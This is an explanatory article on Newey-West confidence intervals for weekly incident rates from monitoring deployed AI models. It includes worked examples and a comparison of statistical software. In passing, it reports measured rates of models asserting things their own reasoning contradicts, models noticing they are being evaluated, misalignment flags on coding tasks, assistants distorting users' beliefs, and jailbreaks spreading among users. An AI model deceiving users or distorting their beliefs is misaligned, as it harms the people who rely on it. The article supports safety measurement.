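# Newey-West confidence intervals for the incident rates of deployed AI models

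## Weekly incident rates and what their confidence interval should cover

A Newey-West confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the average of a time series, whose width accounts for the tendency of successive values to resemble each other. The economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published the variance estimator behind it in 1987, and economists still use it on data such as monthly inflation. Developers of AI models now collect similar series. They sample conversations with a deployed model, check the responses for harmful or misaligned behaviour, and track the rate of each kind of failure, often weekly.

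The incident rate is the number of responses per 100,000 sampled that a grader, either a model or a person, labels as a given kind of failure. If the grader labels 20 of the 50,000 responses sampled in a week as harassment, the harassment rate for that week is 40 per 100,000.

### Where the rates come from

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured rates for 20 categories of failure in ChatGPT traffic. They drew turns of conversation uniformly at random, and a GPT-5 Thinking grader labelled only the last response in each. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour and signs that the model suspects a test. In all they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of the GPT-5 series:

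| Model | Sampling window | Approximate weeks | Approximate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 14 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 4 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 7 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 2 | 700,000 |

For GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses (the model mentions in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation) to 322.3 (the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise). These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and anything with a file attached. A confidence interval does not account for these exclusions, since a larger sample from the same traffic would have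 the same gaps.

An incident rate differs from the scores in most safety evaluations because it is based on a uniform draw from traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results on mental-health conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave an unacceptable response to about 73% of them. Williams and colleagues found 5.2 unacceptable mental-health responses per 100,000 in the ordinary traffic of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model.

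Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that outsiders can rarely produce such numbers because the conversations are private. The published rates therefore come mostly from developers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They screened 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 with a small model, then graded the remainder with a larger one. About 76 in 100,000 conversations showed a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This rate is per conversation, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per response.

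OpenAI has since put forecast rates into its release documents. It makes these forecasts by replaying old conversations through the new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports serious misalignment flags on 34 of 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks, or 63 per 100,000. The previous model had 73 flags on the same tasks.

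Some weekly monitoring is meant to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. *MATRI* (2026) describes a weekly review of a maternal-health assistant's production conversations that looked for recurring failures, and states that the review was not meant to estimate a single safety rate. The reviewers filtered and de-duplicated the conversations first, and they changed the protocol as new failures turned up. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it doesn't produce comparable weekly rates, so an interval computed from the counts would have no clear meaning.

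### The usual error bar

Suppose a developer had graded a different random sample from the same week. The rate would have come out slightly higher or lower. This chance variation, which arises because the developer grades a sample and not all traffic, is the sampling error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a rate p from n independent random draws, its formula is

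standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The binomial, or Bernoulli, standard error is named after the probability model for counting yes-or-no outcomes. For example, the harassment rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4 per 100,000 in about 700,000 sampled responses, which gives a standard error of 3.0 per 100,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 57.5 to 69.3 per 100,000.

If a developer repeated the whole exercise many times, a method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time. The percentage that actually contain it is the method's coverage. If the coverage is only 70%, the intervals are too narrow, but a reader can't tell this by looking at one.

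Williams and colleagues used binomial error bars throughout. Their charts of whole deployments show one standard error on each side, which gives only about 68% coverage. They also charted weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with binomial half-widths, after dropping weeks with less than half the median sample size. They left out GPT-5.4, whose data did not span a comparable part of its deployment.

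Weekly samples are much smaller than the totals in the table, so sampling error matters more. The GPT-5.2 sample averages roughly 27,000 responses a week. At 268 per 100,000, about 72 of those responses contain fabricated facts in an average week. The standard error of the weekly rate is 31 per 100,000, so the 95% interval for a single week runs from about 206 to 329 per 100,000.

Other publications use methods from the same family. Sharma and colleagues used the Wilson score interval, a binomial interval that is more reliable than the textbook one when incidents are few. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test in the GPT-5.6 card to identify forecast changes too large to be noise. This test compares two proportions and treats every graded response as an independent draw. The text of the Astra card gives its 34 flags without an interval; a Wilson interval would run from about 45 to 88 per 100,000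 tasks.

### Two questions, two widths

People use an error bar on an incident rate for two different purposes.

One purpose of grading a sample each week is to estimate the incident rate in all traffic during those particular weeks. The only uncertainty then comes from sampling. If the developer had graded every response, the rate would be exact, at least by that grader's standards. The binomial interval is therefore the right one to use. Williams and colleagues had this purpose when they scored their GPT-5.4 forecasts against the rate in a window fixed in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

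The other purpose is to estimate the long-run incident rate of the present system, meaning the current model with its current users and safeguards. The observed weeks are then themselves a sample. Some had more attacks than usual or an unusual mix of topics, and another eight weeks of the same system would have had a different average even if the developer had graded every response.

It is easy to treat one week's incident rate as the rate for other weeks. Sharma and colleagues multiply their rate of 76 severe cases per 100,000 conversations by a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day and get about 76,000 severe cases daily. This is a fair rough indication of scale, but the data come from one week in December. The sampling error on 1.5 million conversations is tiny: for conversations with signs that a user had actually come to hold a distorted belief, they report 48 per 100,000 with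 an interval of 45 to 52. That interval describes only the week they sampled, so it shouldn't be read as the range for an ordinary week in spring.

A little notation helps. Write the measured rate in week t as

measured rate = μ + uₜ + eₜ,

where μ is the long-run rate, uₜ is the amount by which the actual rate in that week's traffic differs from μ, and eₜ is the sampling error. For the rate in these particular weeks, only the e terms are errors. For the long-run rate, the u terms are errors too.

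The u terms are often correlated from week to week, so high and low weeks tend to cancel less than they would if the weeks were unrelated. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, at a stated lag in weeks. With an autocorrelation of 0.6 at a lag of one week, a week that is 50 above the average is followed, on average, by a week that is 30 above it. High weeks then come in runs, and a short series may consist mostly of one run. Eight such weeks hold less information about the long-run rate than eight unrelated weeks would.

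The effect can be large. Suppose a developer grades 27,000 responses a week for eight weeks, and the long-run rate is 268 per 100,000. Let the actual weekly rate vary around it with a standard deviation of 40, and let the autocorrelation of that movement be 0.6 at one week, 0.36 at two, and so on downwards. The 40 and the 0.6 are invented for the illustration. With these values known, the arithmetic is as follows:

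| What the interval includes | Standard error of the eight-week mean | 95% half-width | Coverage of the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 11 | 22 | 58% |
| Also weekly movement, as if weeks were unrelated | 18 | 35 | 81% |
| Also the autocorrelation | 27 | 53 | 95% |

The binomial interval of plus or minus 22 is correct for the incident rate over these eight weeks, but it misses the long-run rate about two times in five. Grading ten times as many responses from the same weeks would make it miss more often, because the binomial half-width would shrink to about 7 while the half-width needed for the long-run rate would only fall from 53 to 49. Collecting data from more weeks would help.

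In practice nobody knows the 40 or the 0.6, so the developer has to estimate the extra width from the weekly rates. Newey-West does this by adding the covariances between nearby weeks to the variance of the weekly rates. None of the published intervals described above includes such an adjustment. Developers may still make one internally, and they wouldn't need one for claims about a fixed window of past traffic.

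### Why neighbouring weeks resemble each other

Weekly incident rates resemble each other because the traffic, the deployed system and the grader carry over from week to week. Sampling error does not contribute if the developer draws a fresh random sample each week, because one week's error then has no bearing on the next.

Much of the traffic comes from returning users who tend to use the model for the same things, and the mix of topics strongly affects the rate. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those on software development. If one percentage point of traffic moves from software to relationships, the overall rate rises by at least 70 per 100,000 without any change in the model. A holiday or school term that causes such a shift usually lasts longer than a week, and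 a big news story can be a common topic for several weeks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the reasons that past traffic may not match later traffic.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse, and effective jailbreaks spread among users. OpenAI describes a cycle in which it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. In the weeks between the spread of a jailbreak and the fix, the incident rates of the affected categories are likely to remain high together.

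A revision to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, also affects each response until the next revision, so all the weeks in between share its effect. Williams and colleagues name system-prompt updates as a complication in interpreting their weekly series, in which changes within one deployment were often larger than the change from one model to the next.

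The grader also contributes. If it tends to mistake crime fiction for help with violence, it will do so every week, and the measured rate will rise and fall with the popularity of crime fiction. If the developer replaces the grader, the measured rates for all later weeks shift together. Williams and colleagues held their grading procedure fixed partly for this reason, but graders do change between release documents, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards.

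Some of these influences fade and return, as news stories do. Others change the system permanently, which is a problem because a long-run rate makes sense only for a series that is at least roughly stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the covariances between its weeks do not change over time. On 3 October 2025, eight weeks after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle users in distress better, and reported that this reduced poor responses by 65 to 80%. An average over August to November would mix two different systems and describe neither, even with a carefully computed standard error.

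To estimate the long-run rate, a developer needs enough weeks of data to see how the rate varies, from a period in which the system changed little. The entire sampling window for GPT-5.1 was four weeks.

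## Computing the Newey-West standard error step by step

The standard error of an average is the square root of its variance. If the weekly incident rates are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is the variance of one week's rate divided by the number of weeks. If they are correlated, the variance of the average also includes the covariances between them. The covariance of two weeks' rates is the average product of their deviations from the mean, and it is positive when the two tend to be high or low together.

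### The variance of an average of correlated weeks

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_T be the measured rates in T weeks, and x̄ their average. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including the covariance of each term with itself, which is its variance. Dividing the sum by T to get the average divides the variance by T²:

Var(x̄) = (1/T²) × (sum of all T² covariances).

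In a stationary series, the covariance of two weeks depends only on how far apart they are. Write γⱼ for the covariance of weeks that are j apart, called the autocovariance at lag j. Then γ₀ is the variance of a single week, and γⱼ/γ₀ is the autocorrelation at lag j. Three weeks have nine covariances. Three of these are γ₀, four are γ₁ (weeks 1 and 2, and weeks 2 and 3, each counted in both orders) and two are γ₂. In general γ₀ occurs T times and γⱼ occurs 2(T − j) times, so

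Var(x̄) = (1/T) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/T) γⱼ], with j running from 1 to T − 1.

Stock (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity- and Autocorrelation-Robust Inference*, takes one more step. As T grows, the factor 1 − j/T approaches 1 for every fixed lag, and the bracket approaches

Ω = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …).

This is the long-run variance. For a long series, the standard error of the average is approximately √(Ω/T).

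The approximation is rougher for a short series. In the earlier eight-week illustration, the actual weekly rate had a standard deviation of 40 and autocorrelations of 0.6, 0.36 and so on. The long-run variance of the actual rate is 1,600 × (1 + 2 × 1.5) = 6,400, because 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5. Sampling error adds about 990, and only to γ₀, because the sampling errors of different weeks are unrelated. The approximate standard error is √(7,390/8) = 30, while the exact formula gives 27.

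The limit exists only if the autocovariances fade fast enough for their sum to be finite. The econometrician Robinson states the condition as a requirement that the spectral density be continuous at frequency zero. The spectral density describes how much of a series' variance comes from cycles of each length. If the correlation between distant weeks fades too slowly, the variance of the average shrinks more slowly than 1/T and no finite Ω can describe it.

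### Autocovariances from twenty weeks of data

A developer doesn't know the γs and has to estimate them. The estimate at lag j is

γ̂ⱼ = (1/T) × the sum of dₜdₜ₋ⱼ over all weeks from j + 1 to T,

where dₜ = xₜ − x̄ is the deviation of week t from the average. Only T − j products go into the sum, but the divisor is T at every lag. The guarantee against negative variances described below depends on this.

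Take an invented series of 20 weekly rates per 100,000, whose average is 50:

| Week | Rate | Deviation | Deviation squared | Times the deviation one week before | Times the deviation two weeks before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 6 | 36 | | |
| 2 | 58 | 8 | 64 | 48 | |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 48 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −10 |
| 6 | 46 | −4 | 16 | 8 | −4 |
| 7 | 43 | −7 | 49 | 28 | 14 |
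| 8 | 45 | −5 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| 9 | 44 | −6 | 36 | 30 | 42 |
| 10 | 49 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 11 | 52 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −12 |
| 12 | 55 | 5 | 25 | 10 | −5 |
| 13 | 53 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 14 | 57 | 7 | 49 | 21 | 35 |
| 15 | 54 | 4 | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| 16 | 49 | −1 | 1 | −4 | −7 |
| 17 | 47 | −3 | 9 | 3 | −12 |
| 18 | 44 | −6 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| 19 | 46 | −4 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| 20 | 48 | −2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 426 | 319 | 152 |

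Dividing the last three totals by 20 gives γ̂₀ = 21.3, γ̂₁ = 15.95 and γ̂₂ = 7.6. The autocorrelation is therefore 0.75 at one week and 0.36 at two. If the developer treated the weeks as independent, the standard error would be √(21.3/20) = 1.03.

This series is smoother than most real ones. At a rate of 50 per 100,000 and 27,000 graded responses a week, sampling error alone would have a standard deviation of 13.6, about three times that of this series. A developer would have to grade roughly a million responses a week to get a series this smooth.

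### Two sums that fail

Putting the estimated autocovariances at all 19 lags into the formula for Ω always gives an estimate of zero. The sum of γ̂₀ and twice the other autocovariances equals (1/T) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)², because it includes the product of every deviation with itself and with every other deviation. This is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. In the example, the products at lags 1 to 19 total −213, and twice that, −426, cancels the 426 from the squared deviations.

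Knowing the true mean μ would not help much. With deviations from μ, the same sum equals T(x̄ − μ)², which is T times the squared error of the sample mean. Its expected value is about right, but it uses only one sample mean, so it is as erratic after 200 weeks as after 20.

The long lags cause much of the trouble. The estimate at lag 19, for example, uses only one pair of weeks, the first and the last. Keeping the short lags at full weight and dropping the rest is reasonable if the true autocovariances are close to zero at the dropped lags, but the resulting variance estimate can be negative. Stock points out that if only lag 1 is kept, this happens whenever the estimated autocorrelation at lag 1 is below −0.5.

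Positively correlated weeks can also produce a negative estimate. The example's autocovariances at lags 3 to 6 are −2.15, −9.7, −14.2 and −13.9, since high weeks tend to be followed by low ones about a month later. Cutting the sum off after lag 6 gives

21.3 + 2 × (15.95 + 7.6 − 2.15 − 9.7 − 14.2 − 13.9) = −11.5.

A negative variance has no square root, so there is no standard error to report.

### The declining weights

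The solution of Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, was to phase the lags out gradually:

Ω̂ = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/S) γ̂ⱼ, with j running from 1 to S − 1.

The truncation parameter S sets how fast the weights fall as the lag increases. With S = 3, lag 1 gets weight 2/3, lag 2 gets 1/3, and all later lags get 0. With S = 1, only γ̂₀ remains, which treats the weeks as independent.

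For the example with S = 3,

Ω̂ = 21.3 + 2 × (2/3 × 15.95 + 1/3 × 7.6) = 47.63,

and the standard error is √(47.63/20) = 1.54. This is half as large again as the 1.03 for independent weeks. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the 95% interval widens from 48.0–52.0 to 47.0–53.0 per 100,000. Even this is too narrow for so short a series, because 1.96 makes no allowance for the noise in Ω̂ itself, as fixed-b critical values do.

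The rates already contain sampling error, so γ̂₀ includes its variance. Adding a binomial variance would count the sampling error twice. The calculation also gives every week the same weight, however many responses the developer graded that week.

Ω̂ can never be negative because it is a sum of squares divided by a positive number. The numbers squared are the totals of the deviations inside a window three weeks wide as it slides along the series, hanging over both ends. In the example there are 22 totals, starting with 6, 14, 19, 14, 4 and −5. Each week is inside the window at three positions, two neighbouring weeks are inside it together at two, and weeks two apart at one. Squaring the totals and adding them up therefore gives the squares and products of the deviations in the proportions 3 : 2 : 1, which are the Newey-West weights multiplied by three. The squared totals sum to 2,858, and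 2,858/(20 × 3) = 47.63, as before.

The same argument works for any S, with a window S weeks wide. The sum of squares can't be negative, and it is zero only if every week has the same rate. The squared totals are large when high weeks come in runs, because their deviations add up within the window. If high and low weeks alternate, the deviations cancel and Ω̂ is below γ̂₀, so the Newey-West standard error can be smaller than the one that assumes independent weeks.

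The next table compares the two ways of cutting off the sum in the 20-week example:

| Last lag used | S | Autocovariance at that lag | Ω̂ with equal weights | Ω̂ with Newey-West weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 15.95 | 53.2 | 37.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.6 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.15 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 5 | −9.7 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 6 | −14.2 | 16.3 | 44.7 |
| 6 | 7 | −13.9 | −11.5 | 36.6 |

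The Newey-West estimate changes much less from one row to the next. It falls after S = 4, but this is weak evidence that the true long-run variance is small. Subtracting the sample average forces the estimated autocovariances to sum to zero, so some of them must be negative even if all the true ones are positive.

### When the estimate approaches the truth

An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the series grows. According to the abstract of the 1986 working-paper version, Newey and West's estimator is consistent "under fairly general conditions". The main conditions for a series of incident rates are as follows.

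The mean has to stay constant over time. If it moves, the deviations from a single average include that movement, and Ω̂ mixes it with ordinary week-to-week variation. The variance may change over time, which is the heteroskedasticity in the paper's title. Many later treatments assume, more simply, that the whole series is stationary. For example, *HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) assumes this in its recommendations for practice.

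The dependence between weeks has to fade as the weeks get further apart, so that Ω is finite and a long series contains many nearly unrelated stretches. This condition allows for a jailbreak that circulates for three weeks, but not for a permanent change to the system prompt.

Finally, S has to grow with the length of the series, but more slowly. Suppose the autocorrelations are 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, which makes Ω four times γ₀. If S stays fixed at 3 as the series gets longer, the estimate converges to 1 + 2 × (2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.36) = 2.04 times γ₀, about half the true value. If S grows in proportion to the series, Ω̂ stays erratic however long the series gets, for much the same reason that the full sum with a known mean does.

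Consistency only describes how the estimate behaves as the series keeps getting longer under unchanged conditions, so it doesn't establish how close the estimate is after 20 weeks. A deployed model is usually replaced before the series gets long. If the correlation in the example is real, 1.54 is a better estimate than 1.03, but it may still be far from the true value.

### The regression form

Statistical software usually treats the average as a special case of regression, and a developer needs the general form to compare rates before and after a change. The model is

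yₜ = Xₜ′β + uₜ,

where yₜ is the rate in week t, Xₜ is a list of explanatory variables, β is the list of their coefficients and uₜ is the error. The notation Xₜ′β means that each variable is multiplied by its coefficient and the results are added up. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, a residual ûₜ being the actual rate minus the fitted one.

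The Newey-West calculation then has three steps:

1. Multiply each week's residual by that week's explanatory variables, giving zₜ = Xₜûₜ.
2. Apply the declining weights to the autocovariances of zₜ, giving Ω̂.
3. Compute the variance of the coefficients as (1/T) × Q⁻¹Ω̂Q⁻¹, where Q is the average of XₜXₜ′ over the weeks.

If the only explanatory variable is a constant equal to 1, the fitted coefficient is x̄, the residuals are the deviations dₜ, and Q is 1. The variance is then Ω̂/T, as before. Lazarus and colleagues call this case the location model.

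With two or more variables, Ω̂ is a matrix. For instance, the second variable might be 0 before a release and 1 after it, so that its coefficient is the change in the rate. Newey and West's weights also guarantee that this matrix is positive semi-definite, which means that no combination of the coefficients, such as their sum or difference, can get a negative variance.

The method corrects the standard errors and leaves the coefficients unchanged. Generalised least squares, the main alternative, uses a model of the autocorrelation to transform the data before fitting. It can give more precise coefficients, but Stock notes that the usual version also requires the explanatory variables to be unrelated to the previous period's error. That requirement fails in all four of Stock's economic examples, including one relating orange juice prices to freezing weather in Florida. Ordinary least squares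 with a Newey-West standard error needs only the weaker condition that the error averages zero given the same week's variables.

### Getting the same number from software

Most packages have a Newey-West command, but the same data can produce different standard errors because the settings and defaults differ.

Software packages differ in how the user specifies the lags. In Stata, the user enters the last lag m, and the manual for *newey* gives the weights as 1 − j/(m + 1). These are the weights above with S = m + 1, so a user who wants S = 3 enters 2. The Python code in *Source code for statsmodels.stats.sandwich_covariance* (Perktold and Seabold, 2011) follows the same convention. In MATLAB, the user enters S itself, as in an example in MathWorks' *Correct OLS Coefficient Covariance Estimate* that computes the last lag and adds one. The first number in the kernel setting of SAS is also S,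 since entering 5 gives a lag length of 4.

Many packages also multiply the variance by n/(n − k), where n is the number of weeks and k the number of coefficients. This small-sample adjustment compensates for residuals being, on average, a little smaller than the true errors. For the mean of 20 weeks the factor is 20/19, which raises the standard error from 1.54 to 1.58. The adjustment does not correct for using too few lags.

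Prewhitening matters much more. It removes most of the autocorrelation with a simple model before applying the declining weights, then puts it back. In the 20-week example, the model predicts each deviation as 0.756 times the one before. The Newey-West weights are applied to the prediction errors, and the result is divided by (1 − 0.756)², which makes it almost 17 times larger. With the last lag still at 2, the standard error is 3.10, twice the figure without prewhitening.

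Which of the two estimates is closer to the truth depends on how the correlation fades, and 20 weeks of data are too few to tell reliably. The declining weights give too little weight to correlation that lasts beyond a week or two. Prewhitening is meant to reduce this bias, but it extrapolates from the correlation between adjacent weeks, and a small error in the 0.756 has a large effect on the result.

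R's sandwich package prewhitens by default. *Robust Covariance Matrix Estimators* (Zeileis and Lumley, 2026) states that users must switch prewhitening off to obtain the 1987 estimator. In the package's online manual, an example with 20 years of US investment data gives an intercept variance of 594 with the defaults and 359 with a last lag of 4 and no prewhitening. The default also chooses the lag automatically, which may account for part of the gap.

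For the 20-week series with S = 3, the commands give these standard errors:

| Command | Setting for S = 3 | Small-sample adjustment | Prewhitening | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `newey` in Stata | `lag(2)` | always | no | 1.58 |
| `cov_hac` in Python | `nlags=2` | on by default | no | 1.58 |
| `hac` in MATLAB | `Bandwidth=3` | on | no | 1.58 |
| `NeweyWest` in R | `lag = 2` | off by default | on by default | 3.10 |
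| `NeweyWest` in R, with `prewhite = FALSE` | `lag = 2` | off by default | no | 1.54 |

The R package has a second function, `lrvar`, with different defaults. It applies both prewhitening and the small-sample adjustment, and it uses Newey-West weights only if the user selects them. Despite its name, it returns the variance of the mean, Ω̂/T, not the long-run variance Ω̂, so dividing its output by T again makes the standard error far too small.

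Python users can also get the Newey-West standard error from a regression fitted in statsmodels. According to its documentation, users must specify the largest lag to include, and the small-sample adjustment is optional. The confidence intervals use the normal distribution unless the user asks for the t distribution.

Missing weeks need care in any package. Perktold and Seabold's code is written for consecutive, equally spaced periods. If a developer drops a week because its sample was small, as the OpenAI team did in its weekly charts, the weeks on either side of the gap end up next to each other in the file, and the product of their residuals is counted at lag 1 instead of lag 2. The developer should pair weeks by their calendar distance.

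Anyone with the weekly rates can reproduce an interval if the report states S, the multiplier, and whether the calculation used prewhitening or a small-sample adjustment.

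## Choosing the number of lags and the critical value

In the 20-week example, the standard error of the mean ranges from 1.35 to 1.61, depending on which S from 2 to 7 the developer picks. It is best to choose a rule for S before looking at the data, because the developer may otherwise be tempted to keep the S that gives the narrowest interval. S also determines how far the multiplier should exceed 1.96.

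### Too few lags and too many

With too few lags, the estimate leaves out part of the correlation and comes out too small on average. Suppose the weekly rate follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.7, so that each week's deviation from the mean is 0.7 times the previous week's deviation plus a fresh random shock. The autocorrelations are then 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on, and the long-run variance is (1 + 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 5.67 times γ₀. With S = 3, the Newey-West sum aims at

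1 + 2 × (2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.49) = 2.26 times γ₀,

which is only 40% of the long-run variance. With S = 10 it aims at 4.16 times γ₀, or 73%. The shortfall depends strongly on how persistent the series is:

| Autoregressive coefficient | Long-run variance as a multiple of γ₀ | Share captured with S = 3 | Share captured with S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 79% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 61% | 87% |
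| 0.7 | 5.67 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 19.00 | 14% | 38% |

If the variance estimate is 40% of the true value, the standard error is 63% of its correct size. A nominal 95% interval then extends 1.24 true standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and its coverage is about 78%.

These shares assume that the developer knows the mean μ. In practice the developer subtracts the sample average, which lowers the estimate further. If a slow movement keeps the incident rate above μ in most weeks, the sample average is also above μ, and deviations from it tend to be smaller than deviations from μ. For 52 weeks and a coefficient of 0.7, the expected share falls from 40% to 34% with S = 3, and from 73% to 53% with S = 10.

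More lags reduce the bias but make the estimate noisier, because each extra autocovariance adds its own estimation error. In a reasonably long series, the standard deviation of Ω̂ is approximately √(4S/(3T)) times Ω. For 52 weeks, this is 28% of Ω with S = 3 and 51% with S = 10, so errors of half the true value are not unusual with S = 10.

### The textbook rule

One way to balance bias against noise is to minimise the mean squared error of Ω̂, which is its squared bias plus its variance. Andrews (1991), in *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*, worked out the best lag length by this criterion for a whole class of weighting schemes. For the Newey-West weights the argument is short. Define

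ω = 2(γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 3γ₃ + …)/Ω,

which is large when the correlation lasts a long time. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ, it equals 2ρ/(1 − ρ²). Once S is long enough to include most of the correlation, the bias is approximately −ω/S as a share of Ω. The mean squared error, as a share of Ω², is therefore about

ω²/S² + 4S/(3T),

and it is smallest at S = (1.5 ω²T)^(1/3).

A developer who wants to use this formula has to put in a value for ω. As Lazarus and colleagues explain, the common textbook rule

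S = 0.75T^(1/3), with the multiplier 1.96,

comes from assuming a coefficient of 0.25. Rounded up, it gives S = 3 for 52 weeks. This is a low value for the coefficient if jailbreaks and news stories affect the incident rate for several weeks at a time. With a coefficient of 0.7 the same formula gives 2.24T^(1/3), or S = 9 for 52 weeks.

### Letting the data choose S

The developer can estimate ω from the series instead of assuming a value for it. *Long-run Covariance Estimation*, a section of the EViews software manual, compares two ways of doing this.

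Andrews' method fits a simple time-series model, usually a first-order autoregression, and computes ω from the fitted coefficient. In the 20-week example the coefficient is 0.756, so ω is 3.53 and the formula gives S = 7.2. EViews, like Andrews, allows values of S that are not whole numbers. The weights are still 1 − j/S, and the last lag used in the example would be 7.

The other method estimates ω directly from the first few autocovariances, without a model. It comes from West and Newey (1995), in *Automatic Lag Selection in Covariance Matrix Estimation*, which software manuals usually cite by its 1994 journal version. Rizvi, Burt and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space*, set out the calculation for a mean. The steps are as follows, with the figures for the 20-week example:

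1. Choose a pilot lag m, the whole-number part of 4(T/100)^(2/9). For 20 weeks this is 2.
2. Add up the autocovariances to lag m with equal weights: s₀ = γ̂₀ + 2Σγ̂ⱼ = 21.3 + 2 × (15.95 + 7.6) = 68.4.
3. Add them up again, each multiplied by its lag: s₁ = 2Σjγ̂ⱼ = 2 × (15.95 + 2 × 7.6) = 62.3.
4. Compute (1.5T)^(1/3) × |s₁/s₀|^(2/3) = 2.92. Its whole-number part, 2, is the last lag.
5. Add one to get S = 3.

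The ratio s₁/s₀ estimates ω as 0.91 here, about a quarter of the value from the autoregression. Both methods are meant to find the same optimal S, but on these 20 weeks the ratio gives S = 3 and the autoregression gives S = 7.2.

Someone also has to choose the pilot lag, and the choice can change S. The example still gives S = 3 with any pilot lag from 1 to 4, but a pilot lag of 5 gives S = 15 because the negative autocovariances at lags 3 to 5 make s₀ small and s₁ large. Such jumps are rarer in a long series, but a short pilot lag can also miss correlation that decays slowly. For 52 weeks, the pilot lag is 3. With that pilot lag, the procedure would give S = 6 for a series with coefficient 0.7 even if the developer knew its autocovariances exactly, whereas the formula with the true ω gives 9.

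R's `NeweyWest` function also uses this method to choose the lag automatically, according to *Econometric Computing with HC and HAC Covariance Matrix Estimators* (Zeileis, 2004).

The method does not reliably give accurate intervals. West and Newey prove that it approaches the optimum for mean squared error, but in their simulations the tests rejected true values at the wrong rate. Rizvi and colleagues applied it, with the multiplier 1.96, to 4,000 days of simulated insurance payouts. The 95% intervals for the mean covered the true value 92% of the time in one weather scenario and 88% in a more extreme one. Intervals that ignored the autocorrelation covered it only 30% and 32% of the time. The correction was therefore worth making, but coverage fell short of 95% even with more than ten years of daily data.

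### Why an interval needs more lags

Part of the trouble is that mean squared error is the wrong target for a confidence interval. It squares the bias, so a bias of 20% adds only 0.04, whereas coverage suffers roughly in proportion to the bias itself. The noise in Ω̂ also harms coverage, but a larger multiplier can make up for it, as the next part explains. A multiplier chosen this way doesn't correct for the bias, so it makes sense to accept more noise in exchange for less bias.

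Lazarus and colleagues build their rule on this idea. They consider 5% tests, which reject a proposed value of the mean when it lies outside the 95% interval. Such a test should reject the true value 5% of the time. With the adjusted multiplier, their approximation for the excess over 5% works out at

0.115 × ω/S.

A larger S reduces the test's power, meaning that the test is less likely to reject a wrong value. The loss of power is measured by comparing each test with an ideal one that uses the true Ω, after adjusting both to reject true values equally often. In the worst case, the loss is about 0.56 × S/T.

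The loss function they minimise is

0.9 × (excess rejection)² + 0.1 × (loss of power)².

With these weights, one percentage point of excess rejection costs as much as three points of lost power. The minimum is at S² = 3 × (0.115/0.56) × ωT, or about 0.62ωT. They assume a coefficient of 0.7, for which ω is 2.75, and the result is

S = 1.3T^(1/2).

For 52 weeks, this rule gives 9.4, which rounds up to S = 10. For 200 weeks, it gives S = 19, compared with 5 under the textbook rule.

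The weight of 0.9 is a judgement, and other reasonable criteria give somewhat different numbers. In a reply to commentators, Lazarus and colleagues derived the rule for a loss function that counts both rejecting a true value and failing to reject a false one. With a weight of nine to one, the rule is S = 1.9T^(1/2), or 14 for 52 weeks. Equal weights in their own loss function would give 0.75T^(1/2), or 6, which is still well above 3.

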